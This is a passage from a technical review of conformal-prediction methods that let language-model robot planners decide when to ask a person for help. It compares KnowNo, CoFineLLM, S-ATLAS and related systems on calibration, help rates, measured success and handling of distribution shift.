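The right threshold changes as the model improves. After every K rounds of training, the software therefore scores a calibration set of 400 missions with the current model, takes each mission's worst-step score as KnowNo does, and recomputes τ. (The bracket jumps from 0 to 1, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a steep but smooth curve.)

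The test environment was BabyAI-Text, a simulator in which an agent moves through a small grid of keys, balls, boxes and doors and receives text such as "You see a yellow ball 1 step left". The agent chooses among six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking something up. Missions range from going to an object to placing one object next to another. The planner was Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model, trained on 4,000 missions and tested on 400 others. Before training, the model gave high confidence to wrong actions so often that calibration kept all six actions at every step, and the agent always asked for help.

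The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (λ = 0) with CoFineLLM (λ = 0.1), with results averaged over three runs. Training always used a target of 95%, and only the target applied after training varied.

| Target in use | Steps with a question: ordinary → CoFineLLM | Missions with no question: ordinary → CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 76.3% → 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% → 4.4% | 60.0% → 70.3% |
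| 95% | 12.7% → 9.7% | 41.2% → 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% → 13.3% | 37.8% → 38.3% |

At the 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning cuts the help rate from 100% to 12.7%, and the new penalty cuts it by another three percentage points. The penalty shrinks the average set only from 1.138 options to 1.109, but that is enough to eliminate about a quarter of the remaining questions. At a 96% target, the penalty's advantage almost disappears.

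The cross-entropy term was essential. Wang and colleagues also tried an older loss, designed for image classifiers, that penalises large sets whether or not they contain the correct answer. With this loss, the model learned nothing and the robot kept asking for help at every step. The model's scores began so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the model barely affected the loss, so training could not improve the model.

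BabyAI-Text instructions usually name the object that the person wants, so nearly all the questions come from the model's mistakes. Ambiguous instructions could be a problem for this loss. Suppose a person says "Put the Coke in the drawer", means each of two drawers half the time, and the threshold is 0.30. A model that scores both drawers at 0.50 has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. The rival exceeds the threshold by 0.20, so with λ = 0.5 the total loss is 0.79. If the model instead gives one drawer slightly more than 0.70 and the other slightly less than 0.30, the cross-entropy rises to 0.78, but the penalty falls to zero. The uneven scores therefore have a lower total loss, even though they would make the robot choose a drawer without asking. With λ = 0.1, the even scores have a total loss of 0.71, which is lower than that of the uneven scores. Recalibration would also reduce the problem,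 because the less favoured drawer's low scores would lower the threshold. Even so, an engineer with many ambiguous tasks would have reason to keep λ small and to check the over-ask and over-step rates after training.

Labeling plans by hand also takes time. A simulator can supply correct plans for 4,000 missions automatically, but a person would need 40 hours to label that many at the 36 seconds per task that KnowNo's multi-step labels took.

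### Why the final threshold needs fresh tasks

After training, the robot uses KnowNo's procedure unchanged, and the guarantee holds for the new model if the calibration tasks were not used to produce it. The training missions are unsuitable for calibration because the model was trained on them, so they would make the threshold too high. Calibrating introspective planning on tasks from its own library would cause the same problem.

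The 400 missions that set τ during training affect the final model indirectly. The model never trains on their answers, but their scores determine τ, which affects the penalty. The rank argument requires that swapping the new task with any calibration task would change nothing else. Here, a swap would have produced a slightly different model. The effect is probably tiny, since these missions influence training through a single number, but the standard proof no longer applies. An engineer can restore the proof by drawing new calibration missions after training is finished.

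Wang and colleagues note that the calibration set used in training can differ from the one used afterwards. But they describe only three sets, for training, calibration and validation, so they may have used the same 400 calibration missions both in training and to set the final threshold. Both fine-tuned models still planned 98.7% of the separate validation missions correctly at the 95% target, which suggests that any reuse did little harm.

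The CoFineLLM paper also tested the models on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, using the threshold from the original grid world. The four types of mission stayed the same, but the scenes were now 3 × 5 grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. In these planning tests, CoFineLLM asked for help on 6% of steps and planned 98.1% of missions correctly, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee does not apply here, because the new missions come from a different distribution. The result is encouraging, but the new grids are smaller than the 6 × 6 training area, which may have made the missions shorter. A small wheeled robot with an arm then carried out some of the plans in a miniature town, which showed that they could be executed.

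### Looking again before answering

A robot can sometimes find missing information by looking for it. For example, a household robot asked whether the dishwasher is open can go and check. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adapts KnowNo's calibration to decide when such a robot has seen enough. The robot receives a multiple-choice question and starts at a random place in an unfamiliar home. At each stop, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, scores the four answers from the current view.

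Those scores alone are a poor guide to when to stop. Facing a blank wall, the model may still give one answer 90%, simply because it favours that answer. The robot therefore also asks the model whether it is confident about answering from this view, and uses the probability of "Yes" as a relevance score. The two numbers combine as follows, where f is the model's score for an answer:

score = relevance × (f − 1)

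The result lies between −1 and 0. It is easier to read with the sign reversed, as the evidence against an answer, relevance × (1 − f). Calibration sets a limit on this evidence, and the robot drops an answer once any view exceeds the limit. The table shows invented figures for the dishwasher question, with a limit of 0.60. (It leaves out the two filler options that pad a yes-or-no question to four.)

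| View | Relevance | Score for "yes" | Evidence against "yes" | Evidence against "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Kitchen doorway | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Dishwasher | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The view of the wall excludes neither answer, even though the model is confident. In the doorway, the model favors "no" instead, but the view isn't relevant enough to exclude "yes". The third view excludes "no", and the robot stops. An irrelevant view excludes no answers because it gives all of them scores close to the maximum. This differs from Ren and colleagues' description of the score as high when the view is relevant and the model is confident.

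The robot keeps only the answers that have survived every view so far. Calibration scores each past exploration by the correct answer's worst view up to the time limit. If the correct answer would survive every view up to that limit, it is still among the kept answers whenever the robot stops, so stopping early does not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee covers this shrinking set of answers, though, not the robot's final reply. No person is available to choose among the remaining answers, so if several or none remain when time runs out, the robot gives the model's top answer from the most relevant view. KnowNo's argument that coverage leads to success doesn't apply to these guesses. An 85% coverage target also doesn't mean that a single remaining answer is right 85% of the time. If the robot narrows the set to one answer in half of its explorations, and the permitted 15% of errors all fall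 in that half, 30% of those answers could be wrong.

The model also suggested which directions were worth exploring, and the software stored these suggestions on a map because the model has no memory of earlier views. Ren and colleagues used 500 questions about 267 scanned homes, 300 for calibration and 200 for testing. The calibrated rule used about 71% of the allowed steps to reach a 58% success rate, while a rule that stopped when relevance alone passed a fixed cutoff needed 85%. A third rule, which stopped once the answer scores were lopsided enough, often stopped too early because of views like the blank wall.

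Calibration saved time but couldn't make the model's answers about what the camera showed more accurate. Success levelled off at around 60% even when the robot used all its time, largely because the model gave wrong answers about relevant views. In six trials with a physical robot, the robot answered four questions correctly. The relevance rule did equally well but took more steps in two of the trials. In one trial, the model named the wrong floor even though the camera showed a lift with a "2" on its sign. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 300 of the 500 questions, which raised success on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%.

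A robot could look first, then ask a person to choose among the remaining answers if it reaches the time limit. This would restore the link between coverage and success, as long as the person knows the answer. But looking helps only with facts about the home, so more views of the counter would not tell the robot which drawer the person has in mind.

### A separate prediction set for each robot

With several robots, a planner must also decide which robot does what. The simplest extension of KnowNo treats the team as one robot that performs several actions at once, but the number of joint decisions grows exponentially with the number of robots. In the household simulations of Wang and colleagues, each robot had 28 possible decisions, so two robots have 784 joint decisions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. A prediction set of joint decisions also makes it hard for the person to see which robot's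 decision is uncertain.

The S-ATLAS planner has the robots choose in turn. Robot 1 scores its 28 possible decisions and forms a prediction set. Its choice is added to the prompt for robot 2, which does the same, and so on through the team before the next time step begins. If robot 2's set holds two actions, the planner asks the person only about robot 2. Two robots need 56 scores per time step, instead of the 784 needed to score every pair of decisions.

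The guarantee still applies to the whole team's plan. A mission for three robots over five time steps becomes a sequence of 15 decisions, and calibration uses the worst score in it, as KnowNo does for a single robot's plan. Under KnowNo's usual assumptions, the plan is then correct at the target rate. Wang and colleagues also assume that the robots carry out every action without error. A larger team adds decisions, which can lower the threshold just as extra steps do.

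In tests with GPT-3.5 on 110 missions for teams of up to 15 robots, 94.6% of plans succeeded against a target of 90%, and the robots needed help with 4.4% of their decisions. The comparison with the centralised planner had to use two robots and smaller open-weight models, because scoring every joint decision for a larger team was impractical. The help rates over the comparison's 20 missions were as follows:

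| Model and target | S-ATLAS | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2-7b, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3-8b, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3-8b, 90% | 8% | 30% |

S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each one that the centralised planner makes, so their percentages may not be directly comparable. But even if every question fell in a different time step, S-ATLAS would interrupt at most 58% of steps in the second row, compared with 88% for the centralised planner. It would also interrupt a smaller share in the other rows. S-ATLAS took three to four minutes to design a plan, while the centralised planner took 23 or 24.

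Wang and colleagues also tried a less computationally demanding centralised version, in which the model writes four joint options, as in KnowNo. With one robot, the list included a valid option at 95% of steps. That share fell to 85% with two robots, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Letting the model write up to ten options for three robots hardly helped.

### When robots try again before asking

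S-ATLAS has an optional step that can avoid a request for help. If a robot's prediction set holds several actions, the robots restart the time step and choose in a different order. They involve a person only if this fails a fixed number of times. In one mission, a water bottle was in a closed fridge, and robot 1's set held both "go to the water bottle" and "go to the fridge". When robot 2 chose first instead, its set held only "go to the fridge", so the robots didn't need to ask for help. Wang and colleagues tried reordering on five missions, and it removed the uncertainty in two.

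They argue that this preserves the guarantee as long as the calibration missions also use randomly varied orders. But they do not account for the robots keeping or discarding an order after seeing its result. Suppose that, for any order, the set holds only the correct action 40% of the time, only a wrong action 10% of the time, and both actions the remaining 50%. Coverage is 90%, and a robot that asks whenever it has two options succeeds 90% of the time. If the robot instead tries one new order before asking, with the same chances, it succeeds at once in 40% of cases. In another 50% it tries the new order, and 90% of those attempts succeed, which adds 45 points. Total success therefore falls from 90% to 85%.

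Success falls because the robot throws away sets that contained the correct action, and some of the replacements contain only a wrong action. With unlimited attempts, success would fall to 80% if each order gave an independent result. Real orders are unlikely to do so, and the loss could be smaller. The main tests of S-ATLAS did not use reordering, so their success rates are unaffected. An engineer who turns on reordering should measure success again with the same retry rule.

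### Calibrated messages between robots

Robots can also help each other by reporting what they have seen. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two robots three questions each about the same home, such as where a red cushion is. Each robot explores much as in *Explore until Confident* and tells the other about objects that might help it answer its questions. A report about the wrong object can send the other robot to the wrong room, so the system filters the messages.

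A language model classifies how each object in view relates to the other robot's target. Option A means that the object is probably the target, option B that the two are likely to be close together, and the other two options that the object isn't worth mentioning. The robot sends a message only if A or B scores above that option's threshold. Both thresholds are computed from labelled pairs of objects in 20 other homes. A separate rule for accepting an answer to a question multiplies the answer's score by the relevance of the view and compares the product with a cutoff that the engineer sets by hand. Only the message thresholds are calibrated, and the robots never ask a person.

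Even the calibrated thresholds don't give the usual coverage. To keep 95% of correct labels, conformal prediction would set the threshold at about the 5th percentile of the calibration scores. Zhang and colleagues set it at the 60th percentile for option A and the 82nd for option B. If new pairs resemble the calibration pairs, only about 40% of correct A labels and 18% of correct B labels will pass. Their formal statement also treats the threshold as the probability of coverage, although the threshold is a model score. The method is better understood as a strict filter meant to send only a few, good messages.

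It worked well as a filter. On 420 questions in 70 simulated homes, the robots answered 68% correctly after 40% of the allowed time. Robots that explored without messages or guidance from the model needed 80% of the time to reach 65%. The average time to finish fell from 594 seconds to 445. Without the thresholds, robots that exchanged messages did almost no better than robots that worked alone with the same exploration method. Mentioning the same number of objects, chosen at random, was no better. The gain therefore came from which objects the robots mentioned, and it was greatest in large homes. These results support using calibrated thresholds as a practical tool, but a user cannot choose a success rate with them.

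### Missions written partly in logic

In HERACLEs, which gives the language model one sub-task at a time, a person writes the structure of the mission in linear temporal logic and the sub-tasks in ordinary language. For example, a robot has to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered either a drink or an apple. With π₁ for the drink, π₂ for the apple and π₃ for the pen, the mission is:

◇π₃ ∧ (¬π₃ U (π₁ ∨ π₂))

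The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until", so the formula requires the pen to arrive eventually, but not until the drink or the apple has. Software turns the formula into a graph of the mission's stages, finds a sub-task that leads to the next stage, and passes it to the language model along with anything the robot must avoid in the meantime.

In an example by Wang and colleagues, the first sub-task is to deliver a drink, and the model's prediction set contains two actions, going to location A and going to location D. KnowNo would ask the person at this point, but HERACLEs marks the drink as uncertain and requests another sub-task. An apple would also be acceptable, so the robot fetches one instead. HERACLEs also requests another sub-task if an obstacle blocks the way.

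Wang and colleagues attribute HERACLEs's low help rate mainly to splitting missions into smaller sub-tasks, which language models handle better. Switching to another sub-task can avoid further questions, but only if the mission has one available. When deliveries must follow a strict order, there is none, so HERACLEs has to ask the person. Switching also raises the same concern as reordering in S-ATLAS. The robot leaves a sub-task because of what its prediction set contains, so the calibration missions would have to include such switches for the rank argument to apply directly. To get the lower help rate, the user has to write the formula, which is easier than specifying every robot action in logic but harder than giving a spoken instruction.

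### Asking while translating an instruction into logic

ConformalNL2LTL removes the need to write formulas by hand. Given "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", it should produce a formula that requires the robot to pick up the red box eventually and, after that, to be in storage and put the box down. Each piece the language model adds is either a logical symbol or a basic statement such as "the robot has picked up the red box". A separate planner then finds movements that satisfy the formula.

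When the prediction set for a piece holds several options, Sundarsingh and colleagues' system queries a second language model before asking the person. The second model forms its own prediction set, and the system keeps only the options in both sets. If one option remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, the person chooses. If none remain, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

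Trying a second order in S-ATLAS can lower the success rate, but consulting a second model doesn't, because the calibration takes both models into account. The nonconformity score of a past instruction comes from the lowest score that either model gave to any correct piece. At the target rate, every correct piece therefore passes the threshold in both models' sets and so is in their overlap. The threshold is lower than the first model would need on its own, so the first model's sets are larger before the second model narrows them.

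The overlap was still small enough that the share of formulas for which the person had to help at least once fell from 36.5% to 4%. Sundarsingh and colleagues also report a 99% success rate with the person stepping in only 0.378% of the time. These rare questions may be hard to answer, because the person may have to choose between logical symbols such as "until" and "eventually" instead of between two bowls.

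The guarantee covers only the translation. Formulas should match their instructions in meaning at the target rate, but whether the robot can carry them out depends on the planner and the hardware. The translator is given the instruction and a list of the robot's skills, but no description of the room. For "place the bowl in the microwave", a formula about "the bowl" would be a faithful translation, so the system would have no reason to ask. The question of whether the user meant the metal or the plastic bowl would arise only later, when the planner has to match the word to an object on the counter.

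## How closely measured success matches the target

The coverage guarantee holds for tasks that resemble the calibration tasks. To test it, researchers calibrate a planner for a target success rate, usually 85%, and count its successes on separate test tasks.

### KnowNo and five simpler rules

Ren and colleagues made the first such comparison with the simulated arm that moves blocks and bowls. They set the target at 85% and ran 200 trials per method in each of the three settings, where instructions contained unusual names, vague numbers or unstated sides. They compared KnowNo with five other rules:

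- Simple Set is the cumulative rule from the kitchen examples, with its level set to the target.
- Ensemble Set applies the same rule to scores from 20 repeated queries.
- Prompt Set asks the model to list every option that might be correct.
- Binary has the model write one action and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain", and the robot asks if the label is "Uncertain".
- No Help always carries out the highest-scored option.

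KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not consistently reach it. The other three rules can't be set to a target, and their success rates were further from 85%. The simpler rules also did worse as the instructions became more ambiguous. When the instruction didn't say which side, Prompt Set succeeded on only 35% of tasks, 50 percentage points below the target.

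In the kitchen, as in food sorting, Simple Set's level poorly predicted its success rate. To match KnowNo's rate of planning errors, Ren and colleagues had to set the level at 76%, and the robot then planned 87% of tasks correctly. A user who wanted 87% success and set the level at 87% would have been asked more questions than necessary. An engineer could find the right level by trial and error on labelled tasks, but conformal prediction can calculate the threshold directly from such tasks.

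Ren and colleagues also varied KnowNo's target success rate from 75% to 99% in simulation. At equal success rates, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, and as much as 24% less at some success levels in the more ambiguous settings. Binary did well at certain success rates, but users could not adjust it to target a different one.

### The published rates

The table compares target and measured plan success rates for the calibrated planners. It leaves out the simulated table-top tasks, for which Ren and colleagues report deviations from the target instead of success rates.

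| Test | Tested by | Model | Target | Measured | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, kitchen robot | Ren and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 85% | 87% | not given |
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks without the robot | Ren and colleagues | PaLM 2, instruction-tuned | 85% | 86% | not given |
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks without the robot | Ren and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | not given |
| KnowNo, two-armed robot | Ren and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 85% | 84% | not given |
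| KnowNo, food sorting | Ren and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 75% | 76% | 50 |
| KnowNo, original kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 83.0% | 200 |
| KnowNo, original kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 83.0% | 200 |
| KnowNo, safety kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 84.5% | 200 |
| KnowNo, safety kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 84.5% | 200 |
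| Introspective planning, original kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 85.0% | 200 |
| Introspective planning, original kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 83.0% | 200 |
| Introspective planning, safety kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 85% | 85.0% | 200 |
| Introspective planning, safety kitchen | Liang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 87.5% | 200 |
| S-ATLAS, robot teams | Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 94.6% | 110 |
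| CoFineLLM, grid world | Wang and colleagues | Gemma3-1B | 95% | 98.7% | 400 |

The two-armed robot was given the hardest instructions. Each arm could reach only part of the table, and every instruction was ambiguous. For example, a person might ask the robot to pass them a mango without saying where they were standing. The robot asked for help on 92% of these tasks. In ten trials on the physical arms, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

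Most of these models are old. Ren et al. and Liang et al. both used a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023. Gemma3-1B came out in 2025 but is very small, and no model in the table is from 2026. Yuan et al. published their small coverage tests in 2026. An engineer couldn't repeat the KnowNo tests unchanged on GPT-6 Astra, because it returns no log probabilities.

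Calibration controls the success rate with any model, so the age of the models matters less for success than for how often the robot asks for help. The help rates from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how often a robot with a current model would ask.

### How far chance can move a measured rate

A measured rate varies by chance because the test uses a limited number of tasks. If the true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 85%, this gives:

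| Test tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points |

About two-thirds of tests measure a success rate within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% measure one within two. A robot with a true success rate of 85% would score 83.0% or lower in about a quarter of 200-task tests, so the three results of 83.0% are no evidence that the guarantee failed. The nine successes in ten trials on the two-armed robot are compatible with any true rate from about 56% to over 99%.

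Measured success also varies because the threshold comes from a single calibration set, and adding test tasks can't remove this variation. Across different calibration sets of 400 tasks, the threshold's coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Combined with the variation from using 200 test tasks, the standard deviation is about 3.1 points. If one planner calibrated for 85% scores 88% in such a test and another scores 85%, the difference may come entirely from which tasks were sampled.

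### Why the rates centre on 85% instead of 89%

Both groups describe the correction for a single calibration set, which here raises average coverage from 85% to 89.0%. With this correction, measured rates should scatter around 89%, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. But the eight rates Liang and colleagues report for calibrated planners average 84.4%, and the highest is 87.5%.

If the correction had been in force, a single result of 83.0% would occur about 2% of the time. The eight results are not independent, because KnowNo and introspective planning ran on the same two sets of test tasks. A cautious reader could treat them as only two measurements, one for each kitchen, but an average as low as 84.4% would still occur only about 1% of the time.

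The simplest explanation is that the software used an error rate of 0.15 without lowering it to about 0.11. Average coverage would then be 85.0%, very close to the observed average. The paper gives this some support, since its threshold formula and proof both use the user's own ε. Liang and colleagues also report that measured success matches the target across a range of targets, whereas with the correction it should be above the target.

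The test tasks could also have been harder than the calibration tasks, which would lower coverage even with the correction. Using the same tasks for its library and its calibration, if introspective planning did so, could have lowered its coverage, but this can't explain KnowNo's rates of 83.0% to 84.5%, because KnowNo has no library.

The success rates alone don't show whether the correction was missing or the test tasks were harder. Both groups have released code, and the line that computes the quantile would show which error rate it uses. An engineer could also rerun the test by pooling the 400 calibration tasks and 200 test tasks of one kitchen, splitting them at random many times, and averaging the measured coverage. Shuffling makes the tasks exchangeable, which removes any original difference between the two sets. An average near 85% would mean that the correction was missing, and one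 near 89% would mean that it was applied and that the original test tasks were harder or the draw was unlucky.

Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with either interpretation. Their kitchen success rates of 86% and 87% lie between 85% and 89%. For food sorting, the correction would raise average coverage from 75% to about 80%, but 50 trials are too few to distinguish the two.

### What makes new tasks unlike the calibration tasks

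All the rates in the table come from test tasks designed to resemble the calibration tasks. In a home, the robot's tasks can differ from the calibration tasks for several reasons.

A language model may score actions less reliably when they involve new objects. Ren and colleagues' kitchen had 18 possible objects, and a threshold calibrated on those might not suit a counter with a glass jar and a thermos flask. If the model represents the new objects equally well, it may score the correct actions as highly as before, and coverage would then hardly change.

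New phrasing can change how ambiguous an instruction is. In the simulated table-top tasks, KnowNo asked for help much more often when instructions left out which side was meant than when they used unusual names. If an engineer calibrated only on unusual names, correct actions would mostly score highly, so the threshold would be high. A user who then said "next to the bowl" might mean any of four sides, and the intended one can't score above 0.25 on average, so it would often fall below the threshold.

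The same instruction can have a different right answer for a user with different preferences, which statisticians call concept shift. The simulated person in the food-sorting test mostly liked healthy food, so a model that guessed accordingly was often right. For someone who prefers donuts to eggs, the same guesses would be wrong, and the correct actions would get low scores. In covariate shift, the scenes and instructions change but the right answer to each stays the same. A log of instructions can reveal covariate shift, but detecting concept shift requires a record of what the user wanted.

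Changing the prompt or model alters the scores even if the household stays the same. An engineer can prevent this by keeping both fixed, unless the company that hosts the model updates it. Conditions can also change over time. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, mention nightfall and worn sensors, and argue that a robot's observations resemble a time series more than a set of exchangeable draws. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents that act over several steps. KnowNo's whole-task scores account for dependence between the steps of one task, but not for changes from one task to the next.

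A change in the mix of tasks can lower coverage even if no object, phrase or preference is new. Suppose half the calibration tasks ask the robot to fetch something, with 97% coverage, and half ask it to put something away, with 73% coverage. The average is 85%, which matches the target. If the user asks the robot to put things away 80% of the time, coverage falls to 77.8%. If the user mostly asks it to fetch things, coverage rises above the target and the robot asks for help more often than it needs to.

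### Tests on changed tasks

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on three sets of kitchen tasks that differed from the calibration set. One had unfamiliar scenes and instructions, one had only clear instructions, and one had only ambiguous instructions. The target success rate was 85%. Each cell gives the success rate, then the help rate.

| Test set | Tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
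| Original kitchen | 200 | 83.0%, 74.5% | 83.0%, 72.0% |
| Novel scenes | 100 | 80.0%, 86.0% | 85.0%, 61.0% |
| Only clear instructions | 200 | 90.5%, 67.0% | 95.0%, 36.5% |
| Only ambiguous instructions | 200 | 84.5%, 86.5% | 93.5%, 85.5% |

On the novel scenes, KnowNo stayed close to the target with both models. With GPT-3.5 it asked for help more often than on the original tasks, as it should when the scores become less certain. With only 100 tasks, the test rules out a large drop in the success rate, but not a drop of several points. If the true rate had fallen to 78%, the robot would still have succeeded on 80% or more of the tasks about one time in three.

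With GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo succeeded on 95.0% of the clear instructions and 93.5% of the ambiguous ones, so it should succeed on about 94% of a mixture of the two. On the original test set, which is such a mixture, it succeeded on only 83.0%. With 200 tasks in each set, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 11 points. Either the tasks in the clear-only and ambiguous-only sets must have been easier than those in the original set, or KnowNo used a different threshold. The results on those two sets are therefore weak evidence about how a change in the mix of clear and ambiguous instructions affects KnowNo.

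The Prompt Set figures for these three sets also contain an error, since all nine are the same in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo tables. The two models are unlikely to have produced identical results, because on the original tasks Prompt Set found the exact set of valid options 44.5% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 76.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. The repeated row has exact set rates of 46.0% to 52.5%, so it probably belongs to GPT-3.5 and is unreliable for any comparison that involves GPT-4 Turbo.

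The clearest sign that KnowNo is robust comes from a further test with GPT-4 Turbo, in which every task involved a safety decision, such as which of two bowls can go in a microwave. KnowNo succeeded on 83.0% of these tasks, compared with 84.5% of all tasks in the safety kitchen. The success rates of the simpler uncalibrated prompts dropped sharply.

| Method | Whole safety kitchen | Only safety-critical tasks |
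|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Prompt Set with reasoning | 87.5% | 47.0% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0% | 55.0% |
| Auto-CoT | 85.5% | 45.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 93.0% |

To achieve this, KnowNo asked for help on 78% of the safety-critical tasks. Its low threshold kept the safe option in the prediction set even when the model preferred another one. The direct version of introspective planning did even better and asked for help less often, on 72% of the tasks.

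Liang and colleagues give no results for introspective planning with calibration on any of these changed sets. Their three kitchen sets don't appear to test another user's preferences, the change that nobody could detect from the instructions alone. Wang and colleagues report high success for CoFineLLM with unfamiliar objects, but on only 80 missions in small grids.

### Recalibrating on the new tasks

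The most direct remedy is to collect labelled tasks under the new conditions and recompute the threshold. This restores the full guarantee after any kind of change, including a new user with different preferences, and assumes only that future tasks will resemble the newly collected ones.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give similar advice for drones. In their method, a person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops each one that looks unsafe, and the system calibrates an alarm on the states where the person intervened. They recommend starting these flights from positions and speeds that the drone will meet in use. For a household robot, this would mean collecting instructions from the person who will use it, in their own words and kitchen.

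Labelling 25 one-step tasks takes less than six minutes at 13.5 seconds each, but a set that small gives an uncertain threshold. For a target of 85%, without the correction, average coverage is about 88%, with a standard deviation of six points from one set of 25 to another. Adding the 400 old tasks would not help, because the threshold would then depend almost entirely on the old conditions.

### Reweighting the old tasks

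Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old calibration tasks but counts some more than others. Each task's weight is the probability of seeing such a task now, divided by the probability of seeing it during calibration:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The cutoff q̂ is then the lowest nonconformity score at which the weighted share of tasks reaches 1 − ε. (The new task's own weight goes into the total as well, with an infinite score, just as ordinary calibration counts N + 1 tasks instead of N.)

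In the example of fetching and putting away, 400 calibration tasks would include 200 of each kind. Because 80% of new tasks now involve putting away, each fetching task gets a weight of 0.4 and each putting-away task a weight of 1.6. These weights lower the threshold and return average coverage to at least 85%.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A common measure of it, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 294 here. The threshold is therefore about as uncertain as one set from 294 equally weighted tasks, even though the data include 400.

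The method assumes covariate shift and known weights. Weights for two kinds of task are easy to estimate by counting, but for free-form instructions and cluttered scenes an engineer would need to model how common each combination is, and errors in that model would undermine the guarantee. Weights also can't help with objects that never appeared in calibration, because there are no old tasks with those objects to count more heavily. If a new user gives the same instructions but wants the donuts on the other plate, every weight stays at one and the threshold doesn't change.

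### Allowing for a limited change in advance

Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on how much the tasks will change, not knowledge of how they will change. In the HERACLEs paper, Wang and colleagues suggest it as a way to keep the guarantee when missions come from a distribution close to the original, but their system doesn't use it.

Total variation distance is one simple measure of how close the old and new distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the prediction set contains the correct action, so if the distance is at most ρ, coverage can fall by at most ρ. An engineer who wants 85% coverage after a shift of up to 0.05 can calibrate for 90%.

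This protects against concept shift as well as covariate shift, because the limit applies to tasks and their correct answers together. But it covers the worst case, which can be much worse than what actually happens. When putting-away tasks rise from 50% to 80%, the distance is 0.30. Coverage could fall from 85% to 55%, although in the example it fell only to 77.8%. To guarantee 85% against every shift of that size, an engineer would have to calibrate for 115%, which is impossible, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. Even a limit of 0.10 requires calibrating for 95%. The engineer also has to choose the limit without being able to estimate it from the old calibration data.

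### Updating the threshold after every task

An online method changes the threshold while the robot works. After each task, the robot finds out whether its prediction set contained the correct action and adjusts the cutoff:

new q̂ = old q̂ + η × (miss − ε)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct action and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and a target of 85%, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.085 and each success raises it by 0.015. These adjustments cancel out when 15% of tasks are misses.

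Huang and colleagues give a bound for a method of this kind that needs no assumption of exchangeability, even if the conditions keep changing. For nonconformity scores between 0 and 1, the share of misses over any run of W tasks is at most:

ε + (1 + η) / (ηW)

With η = 0.1, the second term is 11/W. The bound on the miss rate is then 26% over 100 tasks, 20% over 220 tasks and 16% over 1,100 tasks. At ten tasks a day, a user would wait 22 days for a bound within five percentage points of the chosen error rate.

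The guarantee now covers only the long-run average, not each new task. A robot could satisfy it by keeping every option on 85% of tasks and none on the rest, which would be useless. The guarantee therefore gives a user less assurance about the next instruction than a fresh calibration set would.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated motorway with 50 other cars. The software predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps ahead and kept a running estimate of its own error. When the prediction, after allowing for this error, indicated danger, the car switched from a fast driving policy to a cautious one. They trained both policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed speeds of up to 50. Each drive ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. At the higher speeds, drives lasted 13.3 seconds on average with the fast policy alone and 34.9 seconds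 with switching, but the switching car drove about 30% more slowly.

The switching car needs a cautious policy that reduces errors once the software has made enough of them. For a robot that asks for help, the equivalent is to ask about every task. It does this when the threshold reaches zero, because it then keeps every option, and it takes the right action as long as the person answers correctly. A steadily falling threshold would also be a sign to the engineer that conditions have changed and that the robot needs new calibration tasks.

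Feedback is harder to get for a household robot than for a car on a motorway, which can measure the actual distance a few seconds later and compare it with the prediction. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer reveals whether its prediction set contained the correct action. When it acts without asking, it detects a mistake only if the person notices and objects. If the software counts silence as success, every unnoticed mistake raises the threshold slightly, and the robot asks less often when it should ask more. The robot could ask whether a random tenth of its unassisted actions were right and estimate its misses from the answers, but each question interrupts the person again.

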